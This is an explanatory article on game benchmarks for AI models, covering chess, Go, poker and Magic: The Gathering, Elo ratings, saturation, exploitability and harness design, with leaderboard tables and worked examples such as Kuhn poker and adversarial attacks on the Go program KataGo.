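# Game benchmarks for AI: difficulty, saturation and harness design

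## What a game benchmark measures and what saturation means

A game benchmark is a test in which AI models play a game under fixed rules and an evaluator turns the results into a score. Evaluators have used chess, Go, poker and Magic: The Gathering, as well as bargaining games, word games and small puzzle worlds. Most models tested today are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and respond to text with text. Evaluators want to find out how well these models plan, handle hidden information and adapt to an opponent. Models improve quickly, so within months a game may no longer separate the best of them, which researchers call saturation.

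Games attract evaluators partly because the rules settle who won. The usual alternative to a fixed list of questions is to have people or other models vote for the better of two replies. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's public testing platform of that name, objects that such judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to prefer wordy answers. Game positions also depend on both sides' moves, so a model can rarely answer from memory. Evaluators can also choose the opponent's strength. The benchmark *LLM CHESS* (2025), for example, rates models by their results against Dragon 1, a chess engine with several skill levels. Each level has an estimated rating on the playing site chess.com, so evaluators can compare models with human players.

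Dragon 1 is a specialised program that only plays chess. A general-purpose model receives the position as text and has to find a move with the same abilities it uses to draft a letter or repair code. Specialised programs have been much stronger players. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, its August 2025 announcement of Game Arena, Google wrote that the engine Stockfish and the game-playing system AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". A game in which machines passed the best humans long ago can therefore still be a hard test for a language model, with the specialised program as a yardstick.

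### One turn of a card game

In Game Arena's poker benchmark, for example, two models play no-limit Texas hold'em. Both start every hand with 200 chips. Before the deal, one player must bet 1 chip (the small blind) and the other must bet 2 (the big blind). Each player receives two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and the players bet at every stage.

In a sample poker hand from Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini holds a pair of tens against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The public cards are a queen, a seven, a six, an ace and a four. The pot has 20 chips, Claude bets 10 more, and it is GPT-5 mini's turn.

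Software now writes the model a message describing the hand in the notation of a well-known poker site: the seats, the chips, the model's own cards, the public cards and every bet so far. The message also includes all earlier hands in the same series of 100. The model has a standing instruction, which professional players helped write, to maximise its expected winnings. By default it should play near equilibrium, but it should depart from that when the opponent shows a habit worth exploiting. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The message does not list the legal moves.

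The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an action, which the software extracts and passes to the game. If the action is illegal, the model gets one more try. After a second illegal reply, the software checks for the model if there is no bet to call, and otherwise folds. In the sample hand, GPT-5 mini calls the 10 chips. Claude shows a queen and a four for two pair and wins the pot of 40 chips. GPT-5 mini loses 20 chips, or ten big blinds.

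The harness is the software between the model and the game. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" and lists constructing prompts, processing answers, calling outside tools and managing state among the harness's jobs. A game benchmark therefore always measures a model together with its harness, and the same model can do better or worse with a different harness.

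The remaining part is the score. Poker players count big blinds won per 100 hands (BB/100), which makes results comparable across stakes and lengths of play. In Game Arena's first full tournament, GPT-5 mini lost about 95 BB/100 over 180,000 hands. It would have lost less by folding every hand, since a player who does that gives up half a big blind on one deal and a whole one on the next, or at most 75 BB/100.

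A game score is mainly evidence of how well a model plays that game, and it is harder to say what the score shows about the model in general. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the skills games call on, such as belief updating and risk management, carry over directly to decisions in finance or disaster response. Their own results give some reason for caution. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest chess rating of eleven models but came eighth of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament and came fourth at chess. If a single strategic ability underlies both games, it was not the main influence on the rankings.

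### Hidden information, chance and the information state

Poker and chess differ in what a player can know. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used library of games for AI research, starts from the idea of a history, meaning everything that has happened since the game began, in order, including the deal of the cards. In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, the player to move always knows which history has occurred. In a game of hidden information (also called imperfect information), such as poker, several histories may fit what the player has seen.

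Chance is separate from hidden information. Game theorists treat dice or a shuffled deck as an additional player that always acts with fixed probabilities. Backgammon has chance, but both players see the whole board and every roll. Dark Hex, one of the ten games that *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes for the current version of Game Arena, has hidden information but no dice or cards. Two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and neither sees an enemy stone until they try to place their own on top of it. Poker has both chance and hidden information. Lanctot and colleagues point out that even rock, paper, scissors is a game of hidden information, because it is equivalent to one player writing down a choice, laying the paper face down and waiting for the other to choose.

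An information state is everything a player knows when making a decision. In the sample hand, it consists of GPT-5 mini's two tens, the five public cards and all the betting. That leaves 45 unseen cards, so Claude could hold any of 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 two-card combinations. These 990 possible histories share one information state, and the model has to pick a single action for all of them. Calling costs 10 chips and wins 30 if the tens are best, so calling is profitable if they win more than a quarter of the time. Whether they do depends on how likely each combination is, given how Claude has bet. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) says the player needs to reconstruct the possible histories that could have led to this point. A chess player doesn't need to do this because the game's full history is known.

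A benchmark's designer partly controls what information the players have. In ordinary poker, a player who wins because the opponent folds need not show any cards. Game Arena reveals both players' cards after every hand, so by the fiftieth hand a model has a complete record of what its opponent held in the previous forty-nine. The designers did this to give the models more to adapt to within 100 hands, but it also makes the game slightly different from casino poker.

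### Scores with a cap and ratings without one

A fixed test has a maximum score because it has a limited number of tasks. This is true even when the scoring rewards more than success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. For each completed level, the scorer divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model used, then squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the model 100, the level earns (10/100)², or 1%. A model more efficient than the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but the total is capped at 100%, so a model that has reached 100% can't raise its score by becoming more efficient.

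Matches between models produce another sort of number, usually an Elo rating. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system for human chess players. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Take a lead of 200 points. Then 10^(-200/400) is about 0.32, and E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect some 76 points, perhaps from 76 wins and 24 losses, perhaps from 52 wins and 48 draws.

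The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. An evaluator could add 1,000 points to every player's rating without changing any prediction, so the scale needs a reference point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their lowest-rated chess model to zero. Because only differences matter, ratings also have no built-in cap. A new model that scores three points out of four against the current leader gets a rating about 190 points higher, and a later model can do the same to the new one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that such play prevents saturation, but the arithmetic alone does not guarantee this. Leads of 800 and 1,600 points both predict almost nothing but wins, so if a model beats everyone, its high rating is nearly meaningless until it faces a closer rival. The game itself may also impose a limit.

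### How a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, because they are at its ceiling or within its measurement error of each other. Its headroom is the gap between the best current result and the highest possible result. Neither term refers to human ability. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 text benchmarks for language models, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note that models may reach human level and still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark remains useful.

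The simplest cause of saturation is a fixed test's maximum score, which starts to limit gains well before any model reaches 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On the standard logistic curve, a small improvement in capability raises a score of 95% by only about a fifth as much as it raises a score of 50%.

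Play can also become as good as the game allows. Plomecka and colleagues list which of their games researchers have solved, meaning that the outcome of perfect play from the opening position is known. Checkers is a draw, and four in a row on the standard board is a win for the first player. Two-player hold'em is essentially solved with fixed bet sizes but not in the no-limit version, and chess remains unsolved. Two perfect checkers players would always draw with each other, and a third player with ten times the computing power could not beat either. The two might still differ in how often they beat weaker opponents.

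Language models as a group are far from that point. The checkers ratings of 39 models in Game Arena span 1,375 points, so a solved game can still separate players when most of them make mistakes. The top three models, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, lie within 56 points of each other, with overlapping margins of error. The ratings do not show whether these three are close to perfect play or only close to each other. Games against a program that plays checkers perfectly would show how close they are to perfect play.

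Measurement error can make the top models hard to rank even when there is plenty left to learn about the game. In Game Arena's poker ratings of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra has a rating of 439, GPT-5.6 Sol 417 and GPT-5.5 412. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratings compatible with the luck in the sample, is 418 to 458 for GPT-6 Astra and 403 to 433 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the Elo formula, the 22-point gap between them means that GPT-6 Astra should win about 53% of their matches. Distinguishing that from 50% with the usual confidence would take roughly a thousand direct matches. If the models really do differ, running more games can reveal the difference, which it can't do when both have reached a score cap.

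Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also score near the highest the benchmark seems to permit. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a better model or a more sensitive evaluation may end. They concede that the two are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of noise and of the highest possible score are rare. In either case, the scores don't help someone choose between the top models. Running more games may help if the problem is noise, but if the models are near that limit, a harder test is needed.

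The opposite problem is a floor, where a benchmark is so hard that every model fails. If every model loses every game to a full-strength chess engine, they all score zero, and the benchmark can't detect improvement in a model that still loses. Matches between models can hide this problem, because one of two very weak players usually still wins. In Game Arena's chess, a model forfeits the game if it proposes four illegal moves in a row, and the weakest models in the first tournament often needed more than ten retries to finish a game. A rating computed from such games may reflect how long each model could keep track of the board more than how well it planned.

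## Choosing a game: chess, Go and poker

Chess, Go and poker have long histories as tests of AI, so evaluators can draw on strong programs, large collections of recorded games and many human players for comparison. The three games make different demands. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and can lose the game through one careless choice, so chess rewards exact calculation. In Go, players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of legal moves in a typical Go position at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves, compared with 80 in chess. Go players also calculate, but they have to judge which of several distant fights matters most. Poker players choose among only a few kinds of action, but they can't see their opponent's cards, and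 their bets reveal something about their own.

### The programs that mastered these games

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes its method as a handcrafted formula for judging positions, combined with alpha-beta pruning. The program searched through possible moves and replies. As soon as it found a reply that made a move worse than one it had already examined, it stopped examining that move and went on to the next. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second.

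This approach worked badly in Go because there are far more moves to search and nobody had written a good formula for judging a position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions with neural networks trained first on human games and then on games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Lee won only the fourth game, and Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, welcomed AlphaGo's loss as a way to find the program's weaknesses.

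AlphaZero followed in 2017. It was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it learned all three by the same method of playing against itself. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a Chess.com article, reports that AlphaZero learned chess in four hours before its match with Stockfish. It won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest.

Poker needed different methods because players can't see each other's cards, so a player must choose one action for many possible histories. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program for two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus played against itself, recorded how much better each alternative would have done at every decision, and shifted its play toward the alternatives that would have gained the most. Over many rounds, its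 average strategy approached equilibrium. A perfect opponent who knew this strategy could win less than 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands, too little to detect with statistical confidence in a human lifetime of play. Bowling's team therefore calls the game "essentially" solved.

No-limit hold'em is much larger because players choose the size of their bets. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the two-player version in January 2017, winning 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. In 2019 their program Pluribus won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands at tables with five professionals. With six players, equilibrium play no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the only evidence of Pluribus's strength is its results.

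The best chess programs are still improving. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, from an April 2026 ranking of engines. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new neural network that raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points. By comparison, fourteen months of work on Stockfish, between versions 16 and 17, added about 46 points under similar test conditions. A chess benchmark therefore has room for scores above those of the strongest engines, although nobody knows how much.

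### Why the games still test language models

Deep Blue and AlphaZero beat the best players with enormous searches or millions of practice games. A language model has neither when it chooses a move by reasoning, so their success did not show how well such a model would play. Evaluators can also use these specialised programs to grade a language model's individual moves.

A model can also become good at chess without becoming better at planning in general. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a small language model that plays chess and explains its moves. They connected a general language model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a network from Leela Chess Zero, which plays near-superhuman chess on its own. Over seven rounds of training, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 they give for the median grandmaster. When they replaced the Leela network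 with a written description of the board, the early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same rating they give another model that lost all its games.

Most of QUEEN's chess knowledge comes from a specialised component, so an evaluator who saw only its rating of 2697 might wrongly conclude that it plans like a grandmaster. Ordinary training on chess can mislead evaluators in a similar way, but to a lesser degree. Chess is therefore better evidence of general ability when the developer has not trained the model specifically for chess, though outsiders usually can't check this.

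### Language models at chess

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. They included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, DeepSeek's R1, V3 and V3.1, and large and small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Some models could reason before moving, while others had to answer immediately or reconstruct the board from the list of earlier moves.

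None of the language models in ChessArena beat Maia-1100, a neural network that predicts the moves of human amateurs instead of looking for the best move. Its rating on the chess site Lichess is about 1600, which Liu and colleagues describe as roughly average for human players. On ChessArena's own scale, Maia-1100 reached 2220 and the best language model, o3, reached 1948. Under the Elo formula, that 272-point lead means Maia-1100 should score about 83% against o3. A few models did worse than a player that picks legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games through illegal moves or replies in the wrong format.

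The better models had more trouble finding winning sequences than knowing the rules. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which piece stood on a square and where it could go, it always named the right piece, and 98.5% of the moves it listed were legal. Yet it solved only 14% of about 1,000 chess puzzles, in which every move of the solution had to be right. On the same test, o3 solved 55.6%, Maia-1100 74.6% and Stockfish 98.4%. Finding a winning sequence is closer to what evaluators mean by planning than knowing how the pieces move is.

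Liu and colleagues presented these results at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, by which time all the models named above were at least ten months old. Newer models have overtaken Maia-1100. The leaderboard chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses anchors, meaning opponents whose ratings never change, to tie its scale to Lichess. Its ratings from mid-November 2026 include these:

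| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, a chess engine (anchor) | 2357 | fixed | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1100 (anchor) | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
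| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| Random legal moves (anchor) | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of 615 points over Maia-1100 corresponds to an expected score of about 97%, and still about 91% at the bottom of its interval. The order of the leading models is much less certain, because some of them have played fewer than 20 games. chessbenchllm attributes the small samples to cost, since a single game with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort costs about four dollars.

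The absolute ratings in such tables depend heavily on the scale. ChessArena rates o3 at 1948 and chessbenchllm rates it at 1334, but o3 trails Maia-1100 by similar margins, 272 points on the first scale and 294 on the second. Other differences can't be reconciled by adding a constant to one of the scales. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also tie their scale to Lichess, rate Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, almost the same as chessbenchllm does, but they rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points higher than chessbenchllm does. Their estimates are based on 32 games per model against eight engines, and their opponents and prompts differ from chessbenchllm's.

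QUEEN's rating has the same problem. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces another chess program, gives QUEEN 2354 on a scale based on Stockfish, 343 points below the rating QUEEN's makers gave it. Showing that a model has reached grandmaster level therefore requires games against opponents whose strength on the human scale is well established. On the evidence so far, the best general-purpose models play like good club players, much stronger than the models in ChessArena but far weaker than grandmasters, let alone Stockfish.

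### Language models at Go

There is less evidence about Go, and it is older. Ma and colleagues tested models on 1,000 positions and counted an answer as correct if it was among the candidate moves marked by KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%, OpenAI's o1-mini 27.3% and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%. A version of KataGo that imitates human beginners scored 67.4%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores of general-purpose models to a shortage of writing in which Go players explain their reasoning move by move, though the internet has plenty of game records. To test this, they trained Qwen models on about 10 million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, together with reasoning problems from mathematics and programming, and then rewarded the models for good Go moves. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 88.1%, and the researchers describe the larger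 model's play as comparable to that of human professionals. Language models can evidently learn Go well, so the low scores came more from what general-purpose models had learned than from a limit on what language models can do.

The general-purpose models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before. Chess ratings have risen so much since then that the gap in Go may also have changed by the end of 2026. A newer benchmark, *TsuGO* (2026), uses life-and-death problems to study how models organise a search. In these problems, a player has to work out whether a group of stones can escape capture, and each problem is small enough to check every relevant line of play. *TsuGO* states that it does not measure Go strength. A high score would not show whether the model can also judge a whole board.

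### How a superhuman Go program loses

KataGo is much stronger than any human in ordinary play, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. Shin won by two games to one, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

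Other players have beaten KataGo without a handicap, and some of them were poor at Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary places a group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board.

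Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which plays badly in every other respect. They can also copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public Go server, without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, tested this defence and two others. A newly trained adversary beat the updated KataGo in 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo over nine rounds, against a new adversary in each, but the last adversary still won 81% of games. They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and an adversary beat it 78% of the time. The defences protected against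 the attacks that the programs had met in training but failed against new ones, most of which were variations on the same ring.

A high benchmark rating therefore describes results only against the opponents a player has met. KataGo beats strong amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three results. Language models are likely to have similar weaknesses, which tests against ordinary opponents alone may never reveal. According to chessbenchllm, language models will probably do worse against humans than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic mistakes.

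### The value of a game and exploitability

In poker, game theory provides an exact measure of what such a weakness costs. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is a player's average result when both sides play equilibrium strategies. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least this much on average, whatever the opponent does. The value need not be zero; in two-player limit hold'em, the player in the dealer's seat wins about 9 BB/100 at equilibrium because that player acts last in most betting rounds. When the players alternate seats, each player's average at equilibrium is zero.

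The exploitability of a strategy is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card. The opener can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the responder can fold or call. After a check, the responder can also check, or can bet, in which case the opener has to fold or call. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

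At equilibrium, the responder always calls a bet with the King, always folds the Jack, and calls with the Queen one time in three. After a check, the responder always bets with the King, never bets with the Queen, and bluffs with the Jack one time in three.

Suppose the opener holds the Jack, the worst card. The responder is equally likely to have the Queen or the King. If the opener bluffs by betting, a Queen folds two times in three, which wins one chip for the opener, and calls one time in three, which costs two. A King always calls. If the opener checks, a Queen checks too and wins the comparison, while a King bets and the opener folds. The opener's average results are:

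| Opener's choice with the Jack | Responder has the Queen | Responder has the King | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet as a bluff | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2) = 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Check, then fold to a bet | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both choices lose exactly one chip on average, so the opener's average result against this responder is the same however often it bluffs with a Jack.

The choice does matter against a responder who adapts. One equilibrium strategy for the opener is to bet every King, bluff with one Jack in three, and always check the Queen, then call two times in three if the responder bets. It loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game for the opener. If the opener instead bluffs with every Jack, it still loses 1/18 against the equilibrium responder. But a responder who knows the opener does this will call with every Queen. A bet now comes from a Jack as often as from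 a King, so calling with the Queen wins two chips as often as it loses two, while folding always loses one.

The opener's average over the six possible deals falls to −5/18. Always bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 5/18 − 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand, or about 22 chips over 100 hands. Playing against the equilibrium responder would not have revealed this, however many hands were played.

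When a player mixes two actions at equilibrium, both earn the same on average against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so using them in the wrong proportions doesn't reduce the player's expected winnings against that opponent. Other mistakes do. For example, an opener who checks the Jack and then calls a bet loses two chips instead of one, so over enough hands that habit would show up in the results against an equilibrium opponent.

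The same reasoning applies to full-size poker. A language model that breaks even with an equilibrium program over a very large number of hands, with the seats alternating, has avoided mistakes that lose money against equilibrium play. But it may still bluff far too often or too rarely, and an opponent who noticed could win a lot of money from it.

Calculating exploitability directly requires the probability of each action in every information state. Bowling and colleagues could do this for Cepheus because its whole strategy was stored in a computer. An evaluator would have to estimate a language model's strategy by presenting each decision to it many times. This is feasible in Kuhn poker, where the opener faces only six different decisions, but not in no-limit hold'em. In hold'em, an evaluator can instead train or hire opponents to look for weaknesses, as the Go researchers did. The amount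 such an opponent wins is a lower bound on the model's exploitability, since a better opponent might find weaknesses that this one missed.

### Comparing the three games

| | Chess | Go | Poker (two-player hold'em) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | None | None | The opponent's cards |
| Chance | None | None | The deal |
| Size | About 10^47 positions | About 10^170 positions | About 10^14 decision points with fixed bets, 10^161 in the no-limit version that Libratus played |
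| Yardsticks | Engines of any strength, human ratings, programs that imitate amateurs | KataGo, human ranks, versions of KataGo that imitate humans | A near-perfect program for fixed bets, strong programs and professionals for no-limit |
| Contamination | Vast numbers of published games and analyses | Many game records, little written explanation | Published strategy advice and solutions, but new cards in every hand |

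The counts in the size row are not strictly comparable, because a poker decision point groups all the hands an opponent might hold. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty for language models. All three games are far too large for a model to memorise a correct answer to every position, and models struggle even with chess puzzles that take only a few moves to solve.

Contamination, the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data, is a more practical concern. A model can learn openings and common patterns from published games, although few positions from the middle of a game will appear in its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of chess positions virtually rules contamination out. On the leaderboard, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a September 2023 model that moves without reasoning, is rated 1643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu and colleagues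 cite an analysis that traced such play by GPT-3.5 to memorised patterns in chess notation. A rating of around 1600 can therefore come from familiarity with chess games, and is weak evidence of planning unless the evaluator also tests unfamiliar positions.

Evaluators can generate such positions automatically. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program plays six random moves for each side, then has Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It keeps positions with a single best move that Stockfish missed. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the 100 puzzles. Five experienced human players each tried a sample of 20, and the best two solved 75%. The sample was somewhat harder than the full set, so the comparison may understate the human lead at that time. Epoch AI can also generate harder puzzles as models improve.

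Chess is the most practical of the three for an evaluator who mainly wants to measure planning. It has the best standards for comparison, and the leading models still play far below the strongest engines. Go may leave even more room for improvement, but there are fewer recent language model results to compare a new one with. Only poker tests how a model handles hidden information, but a poker evaluation has to include opponents that adapt, because a program that plays an equilibrium strategy will not punish every mistake.

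## Magic: The Gathering as a test

Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game. Like poker, it has hidden cards and a shuffled deck, but players also build their own decks, and most cards have their own rules. Two benchmarks from 2026 use the game to test language models. In one, a program enforces the rules, while in the other the model has to apply them itself. The best score on the second benchmark was already close to the maximum by June 2026.

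### How the game works

In the usual two-player game, both players start with 20 life and try to reduce the other's to zero. Land cards produce mana, which players spend to cast their other cards, called spells. Many spells are creatures, which can attack and block. Players hide their hands and draw from their own shuffled decks. Some cards change the rules: creatures can't attack a player who controls Blazing Archon, and a player who controls Recycle no longer draws a card each turn. When a player casts a spell, it first goes onto a waiting list called the stack, and the opponent may respond with another spell, which takes effect before it. If one player casts Dismember to kill a creature, the other can respond with Flare of Denial, which cancels Dismember. Players must therefore decide whether to spend their mana now or save it for a response, without knowing what the opponent holds.

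The number of cards makes the game harder still. *UrzaGPT* (Bertram, 2025) reports that players can choose from 4,095 different cards in the Standard format and 29,084 in Vintage. A deck has at least 60 cards, so even if players could use only one copy of each card, Standard would allow more than 10^134 different 60-card decks. Wizards of the Coast releases several hundred new cards every few months, so players regularly have to work out how to use cards they have never seen.

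Magic has no equivalent of Stockfish or KataGo. Bertram wrote in 2025 that no program played collectible card games at the level of human experts. A Magic benchmark can rank models against each other, but evaluators therefore can't easily tell how far the best one is from strong play.

### The Turing-completeness proof

Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) proved that Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, meaning that players can arrange the cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer can perform. They built a Turing machine out of Magic cards. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

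In the construction, the tape is a row of creatures. Each creature's type stands for one of 18 symbols, so an Aetherborn is symbol 1 and a Sliver is symbol 18. Its toughness, the amount of damage that kills it, gives its distance from the cell the machine is reading. The creature at that cell has a toughness of 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on. One step of the computation works like this:

1. A player called Alice casts Infest, which lowers every creature's toughness by 2 for the turn. Only the creature at the current cell dies.
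2. The death triggers another card, whose text the players changed while setting up the machine. One such card creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This corresponds to the rule "if you read symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".
3. Two more spells raise the toughness of every creature on the right of the tape by 1 and lower it by 1 on the left. The next creature to the left now has a toughness of 2, so the machine reads it next.

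If the machine stops, a blue creature appears and Alice wins with the card Coalition Victory. If it never stops, the game is a draw. No algorithm can therefore predict the result of every Magic position, because it could then decide whether any given Turing machine stops, which is impossible. The proof doesn't rely on luck or hidden information. With the right opening hand, a 60-card Legacy-legal deck can set up the machine on the first turn.

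The proof is little help in estimating a benchmark's headroom, because it concerns the hardest positions that can exist. Headroom depends on the positions that come up in ordinary games and on how much better a stronger player would do in them. In the proof's construction, other cards force every move, so a beginner and an expert would get the same result. A game can also be hard without such a proof. Chess still challenges language models, although a computer with unlimited time could calculate perfect play. Luck also limits what skill can achieve in Magic, because even a perfect player would sometimes draw too few lands and lose. The best possible win rate is therefore below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

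### Early results on choosing cards

Before language models played whole games of Magic, researchers tested them on drafting, a way of building a deck. Eight players each open a pack of 15 cards, take one and pass the rest to the next player. They continue until the cards run out, then repeat this with two more packs each, so every player ends up with 45 cards.

Bertram gave models real drafting decisions from the Kamigawa: Neon Dynasty expansion and counted how often they picked the same card as the human player. Random picks matched 22% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 43% without any special training. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, reached only 13%, partly because it often named cards that weren't in the pack. UrzaGPT, a version of Llama-3-8B trained on a million human picks, reached 66.2%, close to the 68% of a specialised drafting program.

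GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 38%, when Bertram added each card's full text to the prompt. Bertram suggests that the model already knew the cards and that the longer prompt diluted the useful information. But the comparison used only 100 picks, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the difference may be due to chance.

For comparison with GPT-4o's result, *DraftFM* (Ward, 2026) reports that a simple bot that followed expert card ratings matched 44.5% of human picks on a different expansion. Kamigawa: Neon Dynasty came out years before GPT-4o's training ended, so the training data may have included players' advice about that expansion. To rule out such contamination, Ward trained a small specialised network on 149 million picks from 29 expansions and tested it on three others, where it matched between 50.8% and 60.4% of human picks. Other researchers have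 avoided the same problem by inventing a new card game.

A drafting score measures agreement with human players, who don't always agree with each other or choose the best card. The highest possible score is therefore below 100%, and a model that drafted better than people might score lower. The best specialised programs now reach about 70% or 71% on expansions they were trained on. That may be close to the limit, but to find out, researchers would have to measure how often good players agree.

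### Playing with a rules engine: mage-bench

In February 2026 a developer known as GregorStocks launched mage-bench, in which language models play full games of Magic against each other. The games run in XMage, an open-source program that enforces the rules. Mage-bench's *About the Project* argues, as Game Arena's designers do, that competition makes a benchmark harder to saturate, at least until models reach the game's skill ceiling.

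A model plays by calling tools. One tool waits until the model has a decision to make and returns the legal choices. The model picks one with a second tool, and XMage carries it out. In the log of a game from 28 February, mage-bench's *Opus Teach (Rainbow + Wizards) vs GPT52 Philo (Chandra + Goblins)* (2026), Claude Opus first receives its seven cards with their costs and rules, the three lands it can play, and both players' life totals, but only the number of cards in GPT-5.2's hand. Claude has nothing to cast yet, so it plays Thriving Isle, a land that can't produce mana on the turn it arrives, and saves its other lands for turns when it will need mana immediately. This takes a little planning, which Claude can focus on because XMage keeps track of everything else.

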